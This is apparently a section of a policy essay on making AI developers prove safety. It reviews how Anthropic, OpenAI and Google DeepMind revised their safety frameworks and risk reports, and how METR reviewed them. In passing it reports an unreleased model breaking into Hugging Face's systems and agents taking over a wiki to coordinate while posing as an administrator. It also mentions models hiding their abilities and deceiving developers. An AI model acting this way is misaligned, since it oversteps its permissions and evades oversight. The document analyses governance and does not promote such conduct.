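Finding a suspicious thought is also much easier than proving that a model has none. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writes that rigorously proving that a model has no mechanism for deception is "incredibly hard", because researchers might have missed one. So within a year or two, funding could probably produce better ways to catch an untrustworthy model, but not a proof that a very capable one is trustworthy.

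Better detection tools could still give developers more reason to pay for safety work, because reviewers who could use the tools themselves would reject more unsafe systems. Reviewers would need access to the model's internals, which a developer selling a closed model has little reason to offer unless approval depends on it.

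## How frontier developers have behaved so far

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already adopted something like burden reversal voluntarily. Each has a safety framework that sets conditions for continuing once its models become dangerous enough, and each has since changed those conditions. These frameworks are a weak test of a legal rule, because the company sets the standard, judges its own proof and can rewrite both. But they provide the most direct evidence of how these companies behave when they have to justify a release.

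### The first promises

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023. It later counted twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Someone who worked on the idea with METR explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the first goal was to create "forcing functions". If a company has announced that a model with a certain ability is unsafe without certain protections, it has a reason to build those protections quickly. Supporters of requiring proof of safety make the same argument, with a law in place of the announcement.

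Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, promising to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a framework that scored models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing one only if that score was high or lower. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 was less strict. The company listed "critical capability levels" and said it would draw up a response when a model came close to one.

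None of these promises fully reversed the burden of proof. Development could continue by default, and the company didn't have to show that its safeguards were good enough until its tests had found a dangerous ability.

In practice, the tests soon became too ambiguous to show whether the risk was high or low. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available before it ended. In such cases Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, which came closer to requiring proof of safety than its policy did.

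### Safeguards that a threshold produced

Anthropic took that step in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, though it hadn't established that the model could. Its policy then called for a set of protections called ASL-3. These included classifiers, smaller AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous material.

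Anthropic says the policy gave it an incentive to develop these classifiers. The technical record fits this claim, though a company would be expected to praise its own policy. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that their early version cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but needed 23.7% more computing. By early 2026 Anthropic had a version that needed only about 1% more. On $1 billion of computing a year, that would reduce the cost of the safeguard from $237 million to about $10 million.

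OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar steps within about ten weeks. In July 2025, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its ChatGPT agent was highly capable in biology, but treated it as if it were and added monitoring. Google DeepMind added safeguards to a version of Gemini 2.5 that had triggered its early warning for weapons of mass destruction. The three companies may have copied one another, or they may have got similar test results at about the same time. Even so, their responses are the best evidence in their history that a condition fixed in advance can lead to safety investment.

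ASL-3 is also the easiest case, since by Anthropic's own account it was feasible for one company at a reasonable cost. Companies also have to keep safeguards working after they build them. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 disclosed a gap in its classifiers that went unnoticed at the company for eleven months, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Offshore operators had a similar problem with their temporary refuges, which they built to win acceptance and then maintained badly.

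### Delays, staff and computing

In a fairly clear example of a delay for safety, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years in July 2025 to run more tests, and released it the following month. Before the release, its researchers trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what an attacker could do with the model. This was a hard test, and a bad result could have stopped the release. OpenAI had more reason than usual to be careful because nobody can recall weights once they are released.

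Other evidence suggests that developers cut testing when a rival is close behind. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers of OpenAI's newest models had only days to test them, compared with about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That may be true, but automation does little to speed up slow work, such as the laboratory trial that Anthropic found took too long.

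The most specific promise about resources came from OpenAI, which said in July 2023 that it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on aligning superhuman AI. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received anything near the promised share.

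Outsiders could not have checked that promise while it was in force, because OpenAI did not publish how it divided its computing power. The three companies still don't publish safety budgets that can be compared over time. AI therefore has no equivalent of HSE's offshore survey, and nobody outside the companies can say how safety spending was split between safeguards and documents.

### How the conditions changed

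Developers have often changed their safety conditions shortly before those conditions would have applied. Anthropic put version 2.2 of its policy into effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4 under ASL-3. One change removed the requirement that ASL-3 security stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who already had access to systems that handle the model's weights. This made the standard easier to meet, though Anthropic did build the rest of the protections.

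In April 2025, OpenAI revised its rule for when a model is safe enough to release. The old rule required a model's risk score, measured after safeguards, to be "medium" or lower. The new one instead requires OpenAI's own staff to judge that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes this as a stronger requirement. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". This makes the change sound larger than it was, because the old rule already let OpenAI release a dangerous model once safeguards had lowered its score enough.

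A new clause about competitors more clearly loosened OpenAI's commitments. OpenAI might lower its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce the change publicly beforehand, check that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

OpenAI also stopped testing specifically for persuasion. Its recent models had already reached "medium" in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), and under the old rules a rating one step higher would have blocked a release. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its terms of service and by watching for misuse. It also added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities, which are arguably more important. A company that only wanted an easier test would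 have had no reason to add those.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. It has risk tiers for "harmful manipulation", one of the four risks that the EU code requires developers to assess. This category is not identical to persuasion, which OpenAI had removed from its own rules, but it is a small and unusually clear example of an outside rule restoring something that a company had dropped.

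The next revision of OpenAI's framework will be a better test. In August 2026 OpenAI determined that its upcoming Astra system might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity, and said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching such levels (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). Another unreleased OpenAI model had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development after a critical rating until it had specified safeguards strong enough for that level. OpenAI could use the rewrite to specify those safeguards, as the 2025 framework required, or to remove the requirement to halt.

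Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework, although it started from weaker promises. In Version 2.0, the company covered AI systems that deceive their developers, but warned that whether it adopted some protections might depend on whether others did (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the third version, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) described safety-case reviews, which are detailed analyses of how the company has reduced the risks. The company conducts these reviews before releasing a model that has reached a critical level. The third version extended them to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

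Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, raised the security standard to cover insiders and well-funded criminal groups. This is close to the opposite of the change Anthropic made in 2025. But the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds the new section on governance thin and points out that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement. Google DeepMind both writes and accepts the safety case, much as the defence ministry did with the Nimrod.

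### Anthropic replaces its conditions

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the main conditions of its safety policy in version 3.0. The old policy had promised safeguards for each new level of capability. The new one separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Instead of firm conditions, it has a risk report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which Anthropic grades itself.

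Anthropic gives three reasons. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had expected governments to act as the danger grew, but they had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. And the safeguards for the next levels might be impossible for one company to build. For the third reason, it cites a RAND report which found that security that could stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

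Anthropic adds that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's intent. That is a fair point, and Anthropic deserves some credit for its candour. Still, in 2023 it promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third, and nine months after activating the third, it described the higher levels as "largely undefined".

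In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI thinks a company does better to be honest about its limits than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. It values the added transparency, though most of the information still comes from Anthropic. It also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

The economic models may explain why this happened. Anthropic could build the classifiers and afford them, so the condition led it to do so. Anthropic could not build security against the best state hackers at any price, so it changed the condition. A regulator could have refused to change it, but the rule would then have effectively banned Anthropic's most capable models.

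Anthropic has since issued four more versions. The latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. That makes five versions in under five months, which is a lot for a document that outsiders are supposed to hold the company to.

### Late reports and convenient definitions

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety information about three weeks later, in a short document that outside experts criticised for leaving out important results. Google said the release was experimental, but millions of people could use the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model". That may have been reasonable, since OpenAI had more capable models at the time. But OpenAI itself decided what counted as frontier, and that decision exempted it from publishing a report.

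The public can also learn of incidents late. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together, sometimes posing as one of its administrators. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public in early September 2026.

Weak evidence can be harder to spot than missing evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that there was little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that people answer such surveys unreliably. METR had seen this in its own 2025 trial, where experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The review also argued that Anthropic had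 overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, and METR (2026) published one review of the existing text and another that took the planned changes into account. This worked as outside review should, but it improved only the argument. The same was true of about 90% of the objections raised by HSE's offshore reviewers.

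### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. It is 186 pages long, and the part on misalignment is effectively a safety case, though it isn't called one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight claims in its contents, such as "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", with supporting claims under some of them and a section on what could be wrong with the argument. One supporting claim is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. The Nimrod's engineers reasoned similarly from 30 years of flying, but Anthropic also gives other evidence.

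The dispute was about a different part of the report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A company whose models help build their successors could get dangerous models much sooner than anyone had planned for. Anthropic had changed the relevant threshold since February. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the new version as two conditions. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI doing the research rather than from more computing or other resources.

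Within three months Anthropic's public position went from "not yet" to "met":

| Date | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report | AI speeds up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the report | Central estimate just below 2, but "plausible we do exceed" it |
| Early November | Amended prospectus for selling shares | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
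| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | The July models had plausibly crossed it already |
| 9 November | Safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met it, based on expected progress |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the report. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its defence, Anthropic says it thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

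"Not yet by a factor of 2" is hard to call false, but it was a favourable choice of words. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, and nobody can measure the pace of research nearly that precisely. METR's own main estimate in November was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's staff knew that the factor might well have reached 2, but the public read that it had not.

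The omission does not seem to have hidden an immediate danger. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but disagreed about whether an early warning had gone off. That question would certainly matter to a reviewer deciding whether the next model needed stronger protection, though it might not matter to one deciding whether to approve a single model.

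### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR based its conclusions on unusually good access to Anthropic, which gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal data on training, and interviews with researchers from 12 August to 29 October. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

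They subjectively estimated that AI caused roughly 80% of the increase. If total progress has doubled, that means AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. A company could therefore choose another favourable definition, counting only AI's share, and report a figure below two, even though the threshold as Cotra describes it concerns total progress.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa quotes METR's comment that readers had to rely on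 its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help competitors do the same, which would make the danger worse. But a company would also want to keep such an account secret for commercial reasons, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all, and wants Congress to obtain the full version. Under burden reversal, the reviewer would see everything and could keep it confidential, so developers would have less need to choose between secrecy and proof.

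METR has become more independent in its reviews of Anthropic. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) worked unpaid, had ten business days with the model, and let Anthropic review and edit the summary before signing off on it. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) separately assessed the August report under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In November, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether a finding depended on that information. Anthropic agreed to all these terms voluntarily, and it let METR publish an unwelcome result a few days before Anthropic updated a prospectus. This counts as safety investment because it improved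 public knowledge of the risk.

### Why Anthropic changed its answer

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this on "what we expect from future models" and on how fast its work was advancing overall, not on its observations of current models. The previous day's safety report covered only Mythos 5.2, and Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true. The threshold allowed for expected progress, so a company could declare it met before any single model had met it, and Anthropic chose not to wait for clearer observations.

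Anthropic may have changed its answer because newer internal models had strengthened the evidence since August, or because METR had just published. The type of document may also have mattered. Under American securities law, investors can sue a company over a misleading statement in a prospectus, while a voluntary risk report exposes it to much less liability. Anthropic made its most cautious statements in the prospectus, where a reassuring one could have been expensive. This tentatively supports the earlier argument that liability makes persuasion less profitable, but one case can't rule out the other explanations.

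By version 3 of its policy, Anthropic had mostly replaced a commitment that came close to reversing the burden of proof with a duty to disclose information. Version 2.2 had a threshold, defined differently, for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Crossing it required at least the fourth level of security, which is meant to protect a model from theft by hostile states, and Anthropic also expected to need an affirmative case that the model was safe. In version 3, protection on that scale is part of what Anthropic recommends to the industry.

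### The first legal duties

The EU has gone further than the American states towards making such promises binding. Developers that sign its code of practice, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have, must give the European Commission's AI Office a report around the time they release a model, explaining why its risks are acceptable. The AI Office does not have to approve the report first, so the developer still decides whether to release the model.

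Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on the most advanced models. It can demand documents, test models itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with €40 billion in worldwide turnover could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion.

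There seems to be no public account yet of what the model reports contain or whether the AI Office has made any developer change a model. The European Commission says that, in the year before enforcement began, it received information from developers and held technical discussions with them to improve how they assess and reduce risks. Those discussions may have led to real changes, as HSE believed its indirect influence had offshore. But the code lets developers publish only summaries of their reports, so outsiders may never be able to compare what a company told the regulator with what it did.

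American state laws also let companies set their own safety standards. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, but the developer can change that framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would probably have allowed every revision described above.

### Independent ratings in 2026

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, a panel of experts graded nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The grades differ widely by subject:

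| Subject | Best grade | Companies that failed, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 4 |
| Safety frameworks | B− | 2 |
| Current harms | B− | 2 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | 4 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 6 |

The companies did best at telling people what they do and worst at preparing to control much more powerful AI. This could be because they are rewarded more for disclosure than for solving the control problem, or because that problem is much harder. A panel that grades mainly from public information can't easily distinguish between these explanations.

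The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The institute campaigns for requiring developers to prove safety, so it has an interest in showing that voluntary promises fail, but the companies' own documents largely support this finding.

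### Why the record could mislead

The record may understate what a law would achieve. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both wrote that their safeguards might depend on what other developers did, and Anthropic cited the lack of collective action as a reason for replacing its conditions. They may have been looking for an excuse, but in the race models, a company that sincerely wants to be careful behaves the same way when it fears losing to one that doesn't. A rule that covered every developer would remove that reason. It would also stop the companies from rewriting the standard themselves, as all three have done.

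But the companies that volunteered probably care more about safety than the others. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company held back its first Claude model in 2022, before it had any framework. A law would also cover companies such as xAI and Mistral, which both failed the July index. If the most willing companies revised their conditions as soon as these became burdensome, reluctant ones would presumably work harder to persuade a reviewer or escape the rule. Many of the early promises were also easy to make, because in 2023 the thresholds looked years away.

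Requiring proof of safety could also make developers less candid. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been sceptical of the reports but came to think that Anthropic was disclosing a good deal more than it had to, some of it alarming. The eleven-month gap in its classifiers caused Anthropic some embarrassment. If admitting the same gap had delayed approval of a model by a month, at a cost of €500 million, and the regulator had only a 10% chance of finding it independently, Anthropic would have saved money on average by keeping quiet unless the penalty for concealment was more than €5 billion. The largest fine the EU could impose on a company with €40 billion in revenue is less than a quarter of that.
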